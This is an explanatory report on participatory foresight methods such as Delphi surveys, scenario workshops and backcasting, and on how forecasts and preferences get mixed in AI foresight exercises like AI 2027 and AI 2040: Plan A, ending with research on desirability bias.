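# Separating prediction from preference in participatory AI foresight

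## What do participatory foresight exercises ask people to judge?

In a participatory foresight exercise, experts, stakeholders or citizens think through possible futures together, usually to inform a decision. Governments, companies, research institutes and think tanks run these exercises on energy, health, transport and defence, and increasingly on artificial intelligence (AI). Much of the field uses one of four formats: the Delphi survey, the policy Delphi, the scenario workshop and backcasting. Depending on the format, the organisers want to know what will happen, what ought to happen, or what somebody should do about it. The final report may combine these answers under a phrase such as "the panel foresees", so readers cannot tell expectations from hopes.

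### The Delphi survey

In a Delphi survey, a panel answers a questionnaire in several rounds, usually anonymously, and the organisers share the group's answers between rounds. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, developed the technique for the US Air Force in the early 1950s. In the first study, described in Linstone and Turoff's *The Delphi Method* (1975), experts took the viewpoint of a Soviet planner and estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions output by a given amount. Dalkey and Helmer's *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (1963) describes the aim as "the most reliable opinion consensus of a group of experts". RAND's researchers had found that the loudest person in a meeting could prevail over someone with a better argument, and that people disliked giving up a position they had taken in front of their peers.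 Anonymous questionnaires reduced or removed both problems.

*Analysis of the Future* (Helmer, 1967) illustrates the procedure with an early example of AI forecasting. The organisers asked a panel on automation in what year a machine would be available that could understand standard IQ tests and score above 150.

1. Each panellist gave a year. The answers ran as late as 2100.
2. The organisers sent back the median and the interquartile range, which contains the middle half of the answers. Panellists could revise, and anyone whose new answer lay outside that range had to give a reason.
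3. The panel received a summary of those reasons and revised again. Anyone still outside the range had to explain why the opposing argument had failed to persuade.
4. The organisers circulated these criticisms and invited a last revision.

The final median was 1990, with a middle range from 1985 to 2000. No such machine existed by 2000. A survey like this produces dates or probabilities, together with the arguments for the extreme positions. *The Delphi Method* (Gordon, 2016) puts the usual panel at 15 to 35 people. Organisers choose panellists for what they know, so the answers do not represent the opinion of any larger population, or even of a second panel.

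The IQ question came from Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964), the study that made the method famous. About 150 people were approached and 82 took part, including 42 RAND staff or consultants. They were divided into six panels, each of which answered four questionnaires. The panel on scientific breakthroughs assigned probabilities to future periods for each of 49 developments, and the researchers used these to calculate the year by which each development had an even chance of happening. The median for reliable weather forecasts was 1975.

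Even this founding example mixed preferences with predictions, though it looks like pure forecasting. The list of 49 came from an opening question in which panellists had to name inventions that were both "urgently needed" and feasible within fifty years, so their wishes helped to select what they forecast. Someone who expected an unwelcome invention had no obvious place to put it. The study's "thought-provoking" predictions also include the panel's near-complete acceptance that automation would require regulating legislation, which is a view about what governments should do.

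### The policy Delphi

Murray Turoff, an operations research analyst in the US government, introduced a different version in 1969 and published it in 1970. In a policy Delphi, the organisers try to map disagreement about a policy, and the panel rates qualities such as desirability and feasibility separately. In his chapter in Linstone and Turoff, Turoff explains that consensus stopped being the aim because policy issues, unlike technical ones, have "only informed advocates and referees". An expert can estimate one effect of one option, but if that estimate settled the matter for everyone concerned, it would no longer be a policy issue. Turoff therefore wanted to bring out the strongest opposing views, and noted that some sponsors might even ask for a design that hinders agreement.

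The panel, of perhaps ten to fifty people, goes through six phases. It formulates the issue, lists the options, and takes initial positions, which shows where the disagreements lie. Panellists then give reasons for their positions, rate one another's reasons, and reconsider the options in light of those reasons. In principle this takes five rounds, but most organisers manage with three or four by preparing the obvious issues and options themselves. The panel leaves the decision to others, and a committee can afterwards use the resulting options and arguments to formulate the policy.

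Turoff proposed that panellists rate options for desirability and feasibility, and arguments for importance and for confidence that the argument is valid. Panellists may decline to judge, but the four scales have no neutral point because neutral answers add little to a debate. Turoff observed that a significant number of options are usually rated desirable but unfeasible, or undesirable but feasible, and that these options provoke much of the discussion.

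Feasibility is easy to misread as likelihood. On Turoff's scale, an option is "definitely feasible" if it needs no further research, meets no political roadblock and is acceptable to the public, but a government could still go decades without adopting it. Panelists estimate probability only in a possible follow-up, where they judge how likely a desirable option is if someone takes certain actions. A policy Delphi that stops at the four standard scales therefore does not produce a forecast.

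Readers often can't tell who sits on these panels. Vicente Oliva (2026), in *The art in policy Delphi practice*, reviewed 164 studies and found that only 55 described the panel's make-up in detail. Just nine combined researchers, policymakers and stakeholder groups.

### Scenario workshops and backcasting

*Defining scenario* (Spaniol, 2018) draws a shared definition from the many in use. Under this definition, a scenario is a story set in the future that refers to outside forces and is possible and plausible, but it does not have to be likely.

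In a scenario workshop, officials, business people, researchers and residents meet, often for a day or two, to write several stories about the future and discuss what each would mean. In one common method, participants first agree on a question and a year, such as how AI will be regulated in 2035. They list the forces that could shape the answer and pick the two that matter most and are hardest to predict, perhaps the pace of technical progress and the degree of cooperation between governments. Combining fast or slow progress with high or low cooperation gives four scenarios. Small groups write a story for each, and all the participants then discuss which present plans would work in all four. The workshop produces the stories and a list of their implications. Having four stories does not mean that each has a 25 per cent chance, because they were chosen to differ from one another and the real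 2035 may resemble none of them.

Organisers can also ask participants for ratings. *Lessons Learned from a Two-Round Delphi-based Scenario Study* (Schmalz, Spinler and Ringbeck, 2021) describes an exercise on door-to-door air travel in 2035. The researchers drew up 51 draft statements from a literature review and 18 interviews, then cut them to 17. A panel rated each statement on separate seven-point scales for probability, impact and desirability, which kept their preferences apart from their predictions. The researchers then developed scenarios from the results.

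In backcasting, participants start from a desired future and work backwards to the steps that would lead to it. Suppose they want a European Union (EU) in which, by 2035, panels of ordinary citizens regularly advise on AI law. The group first describes that future precisely enough that an outsider could check whether it had come about, and compares it with the present. Then it works back through what would have to be in place earlier, such as a legal basis by 2033, a permanent budget by 2031 and a trial panel by 2029. For each step, participants name who would have to act and what could stop them. They can build this pathway without believing that the desired future is likely. The French tradition of *prospective*, which Gaston Berger founded in the 1950s, rests on a related idea. *Futures Studies as Human and Social Activity* describes its core as a project for the future, in which one imagines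 the future as a whole and chooses the more desirable among the possible and probable futures.

Futurists call the stories from the usual scenario workshop exploratory and those from backcasting normative. An exploratory scenario starts from the present and follows changes that might occur, whether or not they are welcome. A normative scenario starts from a future that someone wants and lays out a route to it. Vicente Oliva notes that this takes a stronger commitment to the outcome from those involved. The finished texts may still look the same. A two-page description of the EU's citizen panels in 2035 could be one of four exploratory stories or the agreed goal of a backcasting group, and readers cannot tell which unless the organisers label it.

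### Possible, probable and preferable futures

These formats draw on a distinction between possible, probable and preferred futures that futures studies, the academic field concerned with this work, has used for decades. Kuosa (2010), in *Evolution of future studies*, credits the three categories to Roy Amara, a former president of the Institute for the Future in California. Amara published them in 1981, along with three premises that The Voroscope's *A primer on Futures Studies, foresight and the use of scenarios* has adapted as the "laws" of the field: the future is not fixed, nobody can predict it with certainty, and present choices influence it. The sociologist Wendell Bell made the same categories central to the field in the 1990s. According to The Futurist's *The purposes of futures studies* (1997), the futurist's main job is to uncover images of all three kinds of future so that people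 can make informed decisions. Tiberius (2011), in *Path Dependence, Path Breaking, and Path Creation*, adds preventable futures to the list.

A possible future is one that could happen, given what we know, and a probable future is one that has a good chance of happening. A preferable future is one that people want. Preference doesn't depend on probability, since people may want something improbable and dread something nearly certain. Preferable futures also differ from person to person in a way the others do not. Two people who disagree about whether an event will occur by 2030 can wait and see who was closer, but waiting may not settle a disagreement about whether the event would be good.

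Inayatullah (2013), in *Futures Studies*, sees the field as having moved over some fifty years from predicting the future, to mapping alternatives, to shaping desired futures. The older purposes remained, but the vocabulary changed. Gordon and Helmer used "forecasting" for mapping possible futures, while three years later Erich Jantsch defined a forecast as a probabilistic statement about the future. This report uses "forecast" in the probabilistic sense, for a judgment of how likely an outcome is. A preference is a separate judgment of how good or bad the outcome would be.

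### One statement, four questions

If an organiser asks a panel whether it agrees that "the EU will set up citizen panels on AI", the answers will mix predictions with preferences, because some people will tick "agree" to mean "I expect so" and others to mean "I hope so". Gordon separates three types of question for planning: whether a development will occur, whether it ought to, and how someone could achieve or avoid it. Answering the third type also requires a forecast of what the proposed means would bring about, which adds a fourth question.

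They also need a more specific statement, such as "Between 2027 and 2030, the European Commission, the EU's executive, will set up at least one panel of randomly selected citizens to advise it on AI." The table gives the answers of two imaginary participants, a digital rights campaigner and a Commission official.

| Question | Kind of answer | Campaigner | Official |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is it? | Forecast | 20% | 70% |
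| How good would it be, from −2 to +2? | Preference | +2 | −1 |
| If it happened, how likely is it that the Commission would change a proposal on the panel's advice within two years? | Conditional forecast | 30% | 30% |
| Should the Commission do it? | Recommendation | Yes | No |

Both positions are consistent. The campaigner wants the panels, doubts they will be created, and thinks a 30 per cent chance of influence justifies the modest cost. The official expects them to be created, considers them a distraction, and would rather spend the money on technical staff. They agree exactly about what the panels would achieve but give opposite advice because they value it differently.

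Other combinations are just as coherent. A third panellist might rate the panels +2 but advise against them because they think a public register of AI accidents would do more good for the same money. A fourth might dislike the panels but recommend them as the least bad way out of a political deadlock. A recommendation depends on both forecasts and preferences, so neither can be inferred from it alone, and a reader could not work out the 20 per cent from the campaigner's "yes".

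### Means and ends

Policymakers can use the four answers for different purposes. Preferences help them choose goals, and forecasts help them choose how to reach those goals. Suppose a ministry wants to raise public trust in the oversight of AI and is weighing citizen panels against the register of accidents. It needs a conditional forecast for each option, estimating how much trust would rise if that option were adopted. If the experts it consults like citizen panels and therefore overestimate their effects, the ministry may choose the less effective measure. Forecasts can also distort stated preferences. Panellists who are sure that the EU will never set up citizen panels may not bother to rate them highly, and the ministry may then conclude that nobody wants them.

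The plain forecast in the first row is more useful to some readers than to others. A national government that must plan around the Commission's decision would want to know whether the chance is 20 or 70 per cent. The Commission makes that decision itself, so it gains little from the number and needs the conditional forecast instead. Helmer had already described the future as many possible futures whose probabilities people can estimate and, to some extent, manipulate. Someone who can manipulate them needs to know what each choice would lead to and which result to want.

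The two kinds of judgment also call for different people. Forecasting questions, as Gordon points out, may require close knowledge of frontier research, while questions of desirability have a moral and political side on which that knowledge gives no special authority. Thirty machine-learning researchers may be a sensible panel to ask how soon a system will be able to do a given job, but whether it should do that job also concerns the people who do it now.

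## Where do wishes and expectations get mixed in AI foresight?

People can mistake preferences for forecasts, or the reverse, at six points in a foresight exercise, usually without anyone intending to mislead: when organisers choose the topics, when they word the statements, when they pick the scenarios, when groups draft a text, when someone writes the summary, and when an outsider reads it.

### Choosing the topics

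Between July and December 2024, researchers held one-day workshops, called the Global AI Dialogues, with 284 members of the public in Germany, Nigeria, Japan, India, Mexico and Bolivia. *Anticipating Risks and Identifying Governance Measures for the Use of genAI* (Ullstein, Hohendanner and Grossklags, 2025) presents the workshops as a way for citizens to anticipate high-priority risks, but they centered on what a desirable future with generative AI could look like.

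The organisers recruited through targeted invitations and open registration, selected for a mix of ages, genders and knowledge of AI, and paid those who took part. Participants discussed either generative AI or facial processing, which includes face recognition. In groups of mostly four to seven, they tried out free tools and picked one of three prepared topics, each with a what-if question. One question was what would follow if facial processing became an established policing tool. The groups mapped direct and indirect consequences, using cards that described risks from the academic literature. They then voted on the most significant consequences, assessed how likely and how serious these were, and ended the day with backcasting.

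Participants answering a what-if question assume that the technology has been adopted, so their likelihood ratings are conditional forecasts, for instance of wrongful arrests if the police use face recognition. The vote is harder to interpret, since people can call a consequence significant because it is probable, terrible or wonderful. Ullstein and colleagues sort the facial processing risks that participants found most relevant into five groups, from misuse and inaccurate results to economic and environmental harm, but they leave out the likelihood ratings, so readers can't tell which risks participants thought probable. Some of the risks may also have come from the cards.

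The closing survey is just as easy to misread. Between 96 and 100 per cent of those who had discussed generative AI, and between 75 and 100 per cent of those who had discussed facial processing, said the technology could be part of a desirable future if it met certain requirements. This is a conditional preference. It looks like enthusiasm if the condition is omitted, and like a forecast if it appears under a heading such as "how citizens see the future of AI". More than nine in ten also wanted legally binding rules, which is a recommendation.

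### Wording the statements

The usual verbs do little to distinguish predictions from wishes. "AI should reduce accidents at work" can be a prediction or a demand. "Could" can describe a probability of 2 per cent or 90 per cent. Scenario writers often describe the future in the present tense, so the verb doesn't show whether they expect an outcome or want it.

The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), in which employers, trade unions and other civil society groups advise on EU policy, held two workshops in 2024 while preparing an opinion on AI at work. According to the EESC's *Outcome of Foresight workshops*, participants produced four scenarios on 27 June and an "ideal vision" for 2035 on 26 September. Both workshops followed a method from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. The EESC's summary does not give the number of participants. At least formally,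 the workshops separated possible futures, covered in June, from the preferred one, covered in September.

The June text, published as the EESC's *The future of AI in the world of work and at the workplace*, already contains much advice of the kind that belongs in the September document. Its first scenario, "Artificial Intelligence for all", describes a 2035 with low international tension and wide acceptance of AI. People in that world regard AI as trustworthy, which is a claim about an imagined year. A later sentence, "Robust checks and balances are essential", is advice to the reader. The scenario also includes the statement that AI systems "can help" prevent hazards at work, which leaves open whether they do. An editor could have moved the advice to the September document and left the scenario intact.

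### Picking the scenarios

The June workshop built its scenarios on two uncertainties, geopolitical tension and social acceptance of AI. The level of tension doesn't indicate what the participants want from AI at work, but the scenarios tie acceptance to many other outcomes. In both scenarios with high acceptance, employers and workers negotiate well, people get training, and the gains spread widely. In "AI for the few", where acceptance is low and tension high, the EESC describes a "total absence of negotiation and social dialogue", along with worse working conditions and a weaker European economy.

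In the June scenarios, acceptance and negotiation rise and fall together. This excludes two futures that seem at least as easy to imagine. Workers might love their AI tools while their unions lose influence, or strong unions might bargain hard and keep AI out of many workplaces. The scenarios assume that consultation produces acceptance and that acceptance produces prosperity. The participants may be right, but this is a causal forecast presented as background, and it favours what an assembly of employers and unions exists to promote. The favourable scenarios do include harms. "AI for us", which combines high acceptance with high tension, has heavy surveillance, mental fatigue and neglect of the climate.

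A more systematic procedure still leaves room for choice. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates a set of scenarios first developed in 2023 with help from more than 70 experts. The original team identified five uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. It removed the inconsistent ones, leaving 13, and the experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative. They were judging how useful the scenarios would be, not how probable they were.

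For the update, the office gathered expert views through workshops and peer review. It separated job losses from adoption, so the scenarios no longer conflate how widely people use AI with how AI affects employment. This is an improvement, and the EESC's acceptance axis would have benefited from the same separation. To balance risks and opportunities, the office also added a scenario with entirely new themes, "Augmented Growth", in which progress continues, many new jobs appear and the economy booms. Balance is a sensible aim for a document that officials will use to test policies, but it means the share of optimistic scenarios reflects an editorial decision.

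The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, likewise chose its five AI scenarios partly because they were thought-provoking. CFG consulted its own staff, a group of outside experts and, informally, other scenario projects, including the one behind "AI 2027". Similarities between published scenarios may therefore come from shared conversations, and readers should be cautious about treating them as independent agreement.

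### Drafting in a group

*Entangled AI* (Köves, Feher and colleagues, 2024) reports a backcasting study conducted with 16 people in Hungary in summer 2022. The panel included AI developers, academics, a lawyer, a journalist and people from non-profit organisations. Only one participant was a woman. On the first day, participants moved between changing groups and wrote short headlines about an ideal future, on themes the researchers had set. The researchers merged the headlines into one vision, which the participants reviewed and revised. On the second day, small groups set goals for 2060 and defined steps towards them for 2050, 2040 and 2025.

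The researchers then mapped how the ideas fitted together and named the result "entangled AI", meaning AI that is closely bound up with people, society and nature and serves all of them. They acknowledge that the participants never used the phrase.

The instruction was clearly to imagine an ideal future, but participants also made forecasts. They presumed that AI would be fully capable of developing itself, yet they still wanted human experts to control its direction. The first sounds like an expectation and the second like a wish, but participants included both in the same future.

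Merging the headlines also hides how participants differed. Most agreed that the profit motive would have to lose its dominance for the ideal to come about. Someone who thinks this desirable but hopeless can write the same headline as someone who thinks it is already happening. Once the researchers combine the two, a policymaker who reads that experts "envisioned" a less profit-driven economy cannot tell whether any of the 16 thought one likely.

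### Writing the summary

In a typology of attitudes to the future of AI, Köves and colleagues classify most participants as pragmatists, people who think that AI poses no danger as long as adequate regulation or controls are in place. They inferred this belief about what will happen from a backcasting exercise, which asked participants what they would like to happen. A convinced pessimist, asked to describe an ideal future and the rules that would bring it about, would also sound like a pragmatist. Köves and colleagues themselves credit backcasting with helping to avoid pessimistic outcomes, which is a good reason not to treat the lack of pessimism as a finding about Hungarian experts.

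The British summary has the opposite problem, because it contains forecasts even though the report disclaims them. The Government Office for Science excludes estimates of likelihood from the report's scope and lists "Not predictions" among its principles. Yet the key findings begin by stating that AI capabilities "will continue to increase". The summary also says that AI-enabled gains "are expected to become the main source" of Britain's continued productivity growth, and that the market for the most advanced AI "is expected to remain highly concentrated".

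That last expectation conflicts with one of the five scenarios, "Open Frontier", in which many companies and countries compete at the leading edge. The office rates this scenario 5 out of 5 for how widely AI development is distributed. By expecting concentration, the office implies that such wide distribution is unlikely, which is still a likelihood estimate, though without a number. Another finding is that competitive pressures drive rapid and extensive adoption "in most futures". "Most" here means most of the scenarios, which the organisers chose for their variety, and a different choice could have produced a different majority.

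These forecasts rest on research and consultation and may all be good, and officials probably want to know what the office thinks. But "is expected" leaves out who expects it and how strongly. A government that wants growth has reason to hope that AI will raise productivity, and readers can't tell from the wording how much of the forecast is hope. In "Slow Burn", one of the office's own scenarios, AI adds very little to the economy.

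### Taking a scenario for a forecast

Some scenarios are meant as forecasts. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of a fictional American company whose AI systems take over AI research and soon surpass humans at everything. Its writers belong to or worked with the AI Futures Project, a non-profit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. They wrote the story one period at a time, asking what would happen next, then threw the draft away and started again, many times.

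According to the AI Futures Project, about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people informed the story. In each exercise, 8 to 14 people play assigned roles for four hours. The project's *About Us* page lists AI company researchers, congressional staff and journalists among past players. The game begins in the scenario's April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that outperforms human programmers and China has stolen a copy. Players have to continue from there even if they find it far-fetched. The games can therefore suggest what might follow from this premise, but they provide no evidence that it will come true.

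AI 2027 states that its scenario is "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that its goal is predictive accuracy. A footnote says that people sometimes mix prediction with recommendation in the hope of a self-fulfilling prophecy. It denies that the scenario does this and expresses hope that the events will not happen. Even with this clear disclaimer, readers could still misread the scenario in two ways.

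Wishes and expectations mix in the two endings of AI 2027. The AI Futures Project team first wrote the "race" ending, which they considered most plausible. They then wanted a more hopeful ending, so they returned to an earlier point in the story and asked what would most likely lead to humans staying in control. The resulting "slowdown" ending is a forecast conditional on an outcome they hoped for. The team warns that this ending isn't a recommendation either, since they disagree with many of the choices in both branches, although they prefer slowing down to racing. Readers can easily mistake the two endings for equally likely outcomes, or for a warning and a plan.

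The other mistake is to take the title of AI 2027 to mean that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can, would probably arrive that year. A note added in November 2025 explains that 2027 had been the authors' single most likely year for AGI, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. The most likely year can still be unlikely. If 2027 had a 15 per cent chance and every other year had less, it would be the most likely year, but there would still be an 85 per cent chance that AGI would arrive in some other year or never. Few of the people who heard about the scenario, whose readers included the US vice-president, will have looked into this difference.

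### A recommendation in the form of a story

In July 2026 the same organisation published *AI 2040: Plan A*, this time as a recommendation rather than a prediction. *Plan A* describes what should happen, but also calls its scenario "plausible enough to aim for". The front page, quoted in Timewell (2026), says the scenario "is not our best guess" about the future.

In the story, the United States and China agree to slow AI development and let each other inspect the data centres where companies train new systems. In the mid-2030s they pause at systems about as capable as the most gifted humans, and use these to work out how to make later ones safe. Around 2040 they give AI systems the final say over some powers of government, including control of nuclear weapons. Superintelligence, meaning AI that beats the best humans at everything while being faster and cheaper, arrives soon afterwards. Without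 the agreement, it would have arrived in 2030.

Critics, including one who had advised on the drafts, object that the scenario is an optimistic forecast rather than a plain forecast or a set of recommendations, and that readers cannot tell which parts are hopes and which were included for realism. The handover of power in 2040 could be the best outcome its writers can imagine, the most realistic of the good outcomes, or the one they thought people would most readily accept. The pace of change is similarly unclear, since the scenario fits centuries of scientific progress into a few years, which hardly anyone has asked for. Its writers might answer that a slower course is politically impossible, but when people known for their caution publish a fast timetable as their plan, a slower one starts to look extreme. One proposed remedy was to remove every date after the agreement.

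Comments by people who worked on Plan A support the objection. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027 and contributed some writing to Plan A, explained several choices in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), speaking only for himself. Kokotajlo explained others in an August 2026 interview with Lawfare. Their explanations show that some parts of the scenario were meant much more as predictions than others.

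| Part of the story | Why it is there | Explained by |
|---|---|---|
| The US government does what the authors advise | Assumption, to show where the advice would lead | Kokotajlo, Alexander |
| China accepts the agreement | Conditional forecast: rivals of the US must behave believably | Alexander |
| Little serious US regulation comes before the agreement | A choice he may regret: he thinks domestic rules would realistically come first | Kokotajlo |
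| Superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030 | The lead author's median, and a change from AI 2027; Kokotajlo himself expects it sooner | Kokotajlo |
| Superintelligence follows soon after the handover in 2040 | "Narrative flow": if the AI systems need until 2100, people should wait | Alexander |

A reader who has only the story could read any of these as advice or as a prediction. The last is the most awkward, because the year in the title is also the year of an event that is there partly to keep the story moving.

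*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025), published while its authors were working on Plan A, defends scenario writing as a way to test plans. It argues that many proposals fail when someone tries to describe a plausible world in which they help. A promise to retrain workers looks weaker once AI in the story can also do the jobs they have retrained for. A scenario for "Beat China" has to describe what the winner does next. The authors also caught a mistake of their own this way. They wanted the two countries to agree on a pause, but much of the technology for checking compliance did not yet exist, so they added a crash programme to develop it earlier in the story. The paper claims only that a plan should be able to pass this test, and compares it to asking a building contractor for a blueprint, which is not enough on its own to win the contract.

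This is a good argument for writing scenarios, and the example of the missing technology supports it. It also partly answers those who call Plan A unrealistic, because testing where advice leads requires assuming that someone follows it. Kokotajlo, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), thinks it is worth recommending what would be good even to an audience that probably won't listen.

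The AI Futures Project had conceded a version of the complaint about labelling before the critics raised it. A scenario follows one path, so it does not show which parts its writers are sure of or which details matter to the argument. Writing it can also make them overconfident, since people judge events more likely when they can easily imagine them. The project recommends supplements, expandable boxes and footnotes as a partial remedy, and Plan A has more than a dozen supplements. Notes on confidence would address only half of the critics' complaint. A probability could show readers how likely the 2040 handover is if governments follow the plan, but not whether Plan A's writers would rather wait until 2060.

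## Do people rate the futures they want as more likely?

People tend to expect what they want, but psychologists disagree about how often the wanting causes the expectation. In the 1932 US presidential election, 93 per cent of Franklin Roosevelt's supporters predicted that he would win, and 73 per cent of Herbert Hoover's supporters predicted that Hoover would, though he lost heavily. *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2007) reviews decades of similar findings among voters, sports fans and professional investment managers. In US presidential elections between 1950 and 1982, the correlation between how people meant to vote and whom they expected to win ranged from 0.42 to 0.68.

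Desirability bias means rating an outcome as more likely because one wants it, or less likely because one does not. People can also want an outcome but expect it for a separate reason. Suppose a panel of battery researchers wants cheap batteries, and expects them soon because its members have seen the laboratory results. An official who lowers the panel's forecast to correct for wishful thinking will make it less accurate.

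### Two findings from Delphi surveys

Ecken, Gnatzy and von der Gracht (2011), in *Desirability bias in foresight*, analysed six Delphi surveys and found that panellists, like voters, rated desirable projections as more likely than neutral ones and undesirable projections as less likely. The difference shrank over the rounds but did not always disappear. It may have shrunk because panellists learned from one another's arguments or because they moved towards the group. Winkler and Moser (2016), in *Biases in future-oriented Delphi studies*, list desirability bias among the errors in first estimates and a pull towards the majority among those in later rounds.

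Ecken and colleagues warn especially about panels whose members share a strong wish. Suppose wanting an outcome raises each person's estimate of its likelihood by ten percentage points, and dreading it lowers the estimate by the same amount. If half the panel wants the outcome and half dreads it, the errors cancel in the average. If everyone wants it, the average is ten points too high, and panellists see only agreement in the feedback between rounds.

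One proposed calculation, carried out after the survey, identifies and quantifies desirability bias in a panel's results. It is meant to complement the usual results, which is sensible. An organiser who subtracted the whole difference from the panel's estimates would be assuming that desirable projections are no more probable than neutral ones. That is often false, since governments and companies spend a lot of money to bring about things people want.

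Cuhls, Dragomir and colleagues (2022) expected to find the bias in a large survey for the European Commission but did not, as they report in *Probability and desirability of future developments*. The survey was part of BOHEMIA, a project that helped set priorities for EU research funding. The project looked ahead to 2038, according to Fraunhofer ISI's *BOHEMIA* page. Respondents estimated when each statement would come true and backed their estimates with arguments. Everyone could see the arguments, ranked in real time by how many people had chosen them.

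To test for desirability bias, Cuhls and colleagues looked at the votes for arguments that called a statement desirable. Respondents did not give earlier dates to statements with more of these votes. However, the average date was associated with the feasibility that respondents expressed in their arguments.

The conflict with the six earlier surveys may come largely from the measures. BOHEMIA counted votes for arguments rather than asking people to rate desirability. A cure for dementia might attract few votes for "this would be desirable" because nobody thinks it needs saying, while a disputed technology might attract many. BOHEMIA also asked for dates rather than probabilities, and someone who gives a development a 30 per cent chance of ever happening can still answer that, if it comes, it will come by 2030. Finally, respondents saw one another's arguments while they were answering, which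 may have had the same effect as the later rounds in the older surveys.

Comparing one statement with another can also hide a real bias. Suppose wishful thinking makes estimated dates three years earlier, but the most desirable developments are also the hardest and take three years longer. The two effects cancel out, so the researcher finds no correlation. Comparing desirable projections with neutral ones can instead suggest a bias that isn't there, because the desirable ones may deserve their higher probabilities. It would be cleaner to check, for each statement, whether the panellists who most want the outcome also think it most likely. That removes differences between statements, but it doesn't show what causes what.

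### Are experts too hopeful about their own fields?

Experts often have a personal interest in the futures they forecast, so it makes sense to check their forecasts for wishful thinking. In *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, Tichy (2002) used a German technology Delphi from 1993 and an Austrian one from 1998, in which panellists rated their own knowledge of each topic. Panellists who claimed more knowledge were more optimistic. Among those with the top self-rating, people in business were more optimistic than people in universities or public administration, especially about whether an innovation would be realised, how new it was, and the chances of leading in its commercial use.

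Tichy argues that top experts are optimistic because they are personally involved and underestimate how hard it is to finish an innovation and get it widely adopted. Top experts in companies and universities gave different answers, which suggests that greater knowledge alone doesn't explain their optimism. However, those in business may know about unannounced products, or may hope that an optimistic survey will attract public money.

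Tichy recommends panels that mix top specialists with people of other grades and affiliations, but still considers self-rating an appropriate way to select experts. Dropping the experts altogether would probably be a mistake. Werner and Zeidler (2026), in *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy*, asked 127 professional economists and a representative sample of 6,200 German households to predict the results of a large experiment on education policy, and the economists were far more accurate. But economists predicting the result of someone else's experiment have less reason for wishful thinking than engineers predicting the success of their own industry.

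Comparing experts' estimates with what later happened can show that the estimates were too early, but not that wishful thinking was the cause. The experts may not have known about a technical obstacle, or a funder may have withdrawn. Krizan and Windschitl leave studies that show only overoptimism out of their review for this reason. The comparison would be more informative if the experts had also rated how desirable each development was when they made their estimates. If they had predicted unwelcome developments too early as well, wishful thinking could hardly be the main cause.

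### Other reasons why wanting and expecting go together

People can also come to prefer a future because they expect it. Some voters start to favor a candidate because they think the candidate will win, and someone who is sure that automation is coming may come to accept it. One piece of information can also shape both judgments. For example, a voter who learns that a candidate is competent may conclude that the candidate deserves to win and that other voters will agree.

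Careers also produce the correlation. People who think nuclear fusion is feasible are more likely to become fusion researchers than people who think it hopeless, and after twenty years in the field they will want it to work. A survey of fusion researchers would find that they both want fusion to work and expect it to, even if their hopes had never affected their estimates.

People can also make the things they want more likely. A runner who badly wants to win will train harder, and is right to expect a better result. Krizan and Windschitl therefore restrict desirability bias to outcomes that the forecaster does not control. This makes the concept hard to apply to policy foresight, because organisers like to invite people with influence. If the officials who decide on a budget both want a programme and expect it to happen, their expectation may reflect their own plans rather than bias.

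Finally, panellists may report something other than what they believe. They may overstate a technology's chances of success to win support for it, or predict success out of loyalty.

### Experiments with cards, beads and prizes

Experimenters can rule out most of these explanations by deciding at random which outcome a participant will want. In a 1951 experiment that Krizan and Windschitl describe, Marks asked children whether they really expected to draw a picture card from a pack, then had them draw. In some packs a picture card won a point, and in others it lost one. When only one card in ten had a picture, almost half the children expected to draw one if it would win them a point, but none did if it would lose them one. Adults showed a much smaller effect in a later version, expecting the card 61 per cent of the time when it won points and 48 per cent when it lost them.

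Krizan and Windschitl combined the results of such experiments in a meta-analysis and found that the effect depended heavily on what researchers asked. When adults had to predict what would happen in games of chance, the odds of predicting an outcome were 2.26 times as high if they wanted it (12 samples, 841 people). At that ratio, if half of a group predicts a card that would cost them money, about 69 per cent will predict a card that pays. When participants instead had to judge how likely the outcome was, the effect was almost zero, at 0.01 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers spread; 9 samples, 286 people). In half of the individual results, people rated the outcome they wanted as less likely.

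For events outside games of chance, such as contests between two teams, wanting an outcome had a small but real effect on how likely people judged it to be, at 0.20 standard deviations (5 samples, 409 people). In a panel whose probability estimates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, that would be a shift of 4 percentage points.

Windschitl, Smith and colleagues (2010), in *The desirability bias in predictions*, argue that people's wishes affect their predictions of an outcome more than their estimates of its probability because predicting can involve guessing. If a deck has five blue cards and five orange ones, people asked for the probability of blue can answer 50 per cent. People asked which colour will come up have to guess, and if blue pays a dollar they may as well guess blue, even though they don't believe it is more likely. Five experiments supported this explanation.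 In the first, a computer told participants what each card was worth, so that the experimenter could not nudge them towards the hopeful answer, and they still tended to predict the card they wanted. A Delphi question such as "Will this happen by 2035, yes or no?" is therefore more open to this bias than a request for a probability, particularly when the panel has little evidence.

In *The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect*, Bar-Hillel and Budescu (1995) ran seven experiments to test whether people judge outcomes they want as more likely, and found little evidence that they do. In four of them, participants saw a grid or a jar of beads in two colours and estimated the chance of drawing one colour at random. They did not give higher estimates when that colour would win them money, and in two of the experiments they gave slightly lower ones. In two more, participants read stories about contests,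 such as two firms bidding for a contract. Making one side more attractive in the story did not change its estimated chances, but promising participants a lottery ticket if that side won raised them slightly. In the last experiment, the prize depended on whether the Dow Jones share index would move by more than 20 points in a week. Participants who wanted a big move did not think it more likely, though a $20 reward for the most accurate participant may have reduced wishful thinking.

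Bar-Hillel and Budescu conclude that wishes affect which evidence comes to mind, but not how people judge a given body of evidence. If they are right, bead-jar experiments are poorly suited to detecting desirability bias, because all the evidence is in view. A panellist asked about energy in 2040 has to decide what counts as evidence, and may recall encouraging examples more easily.

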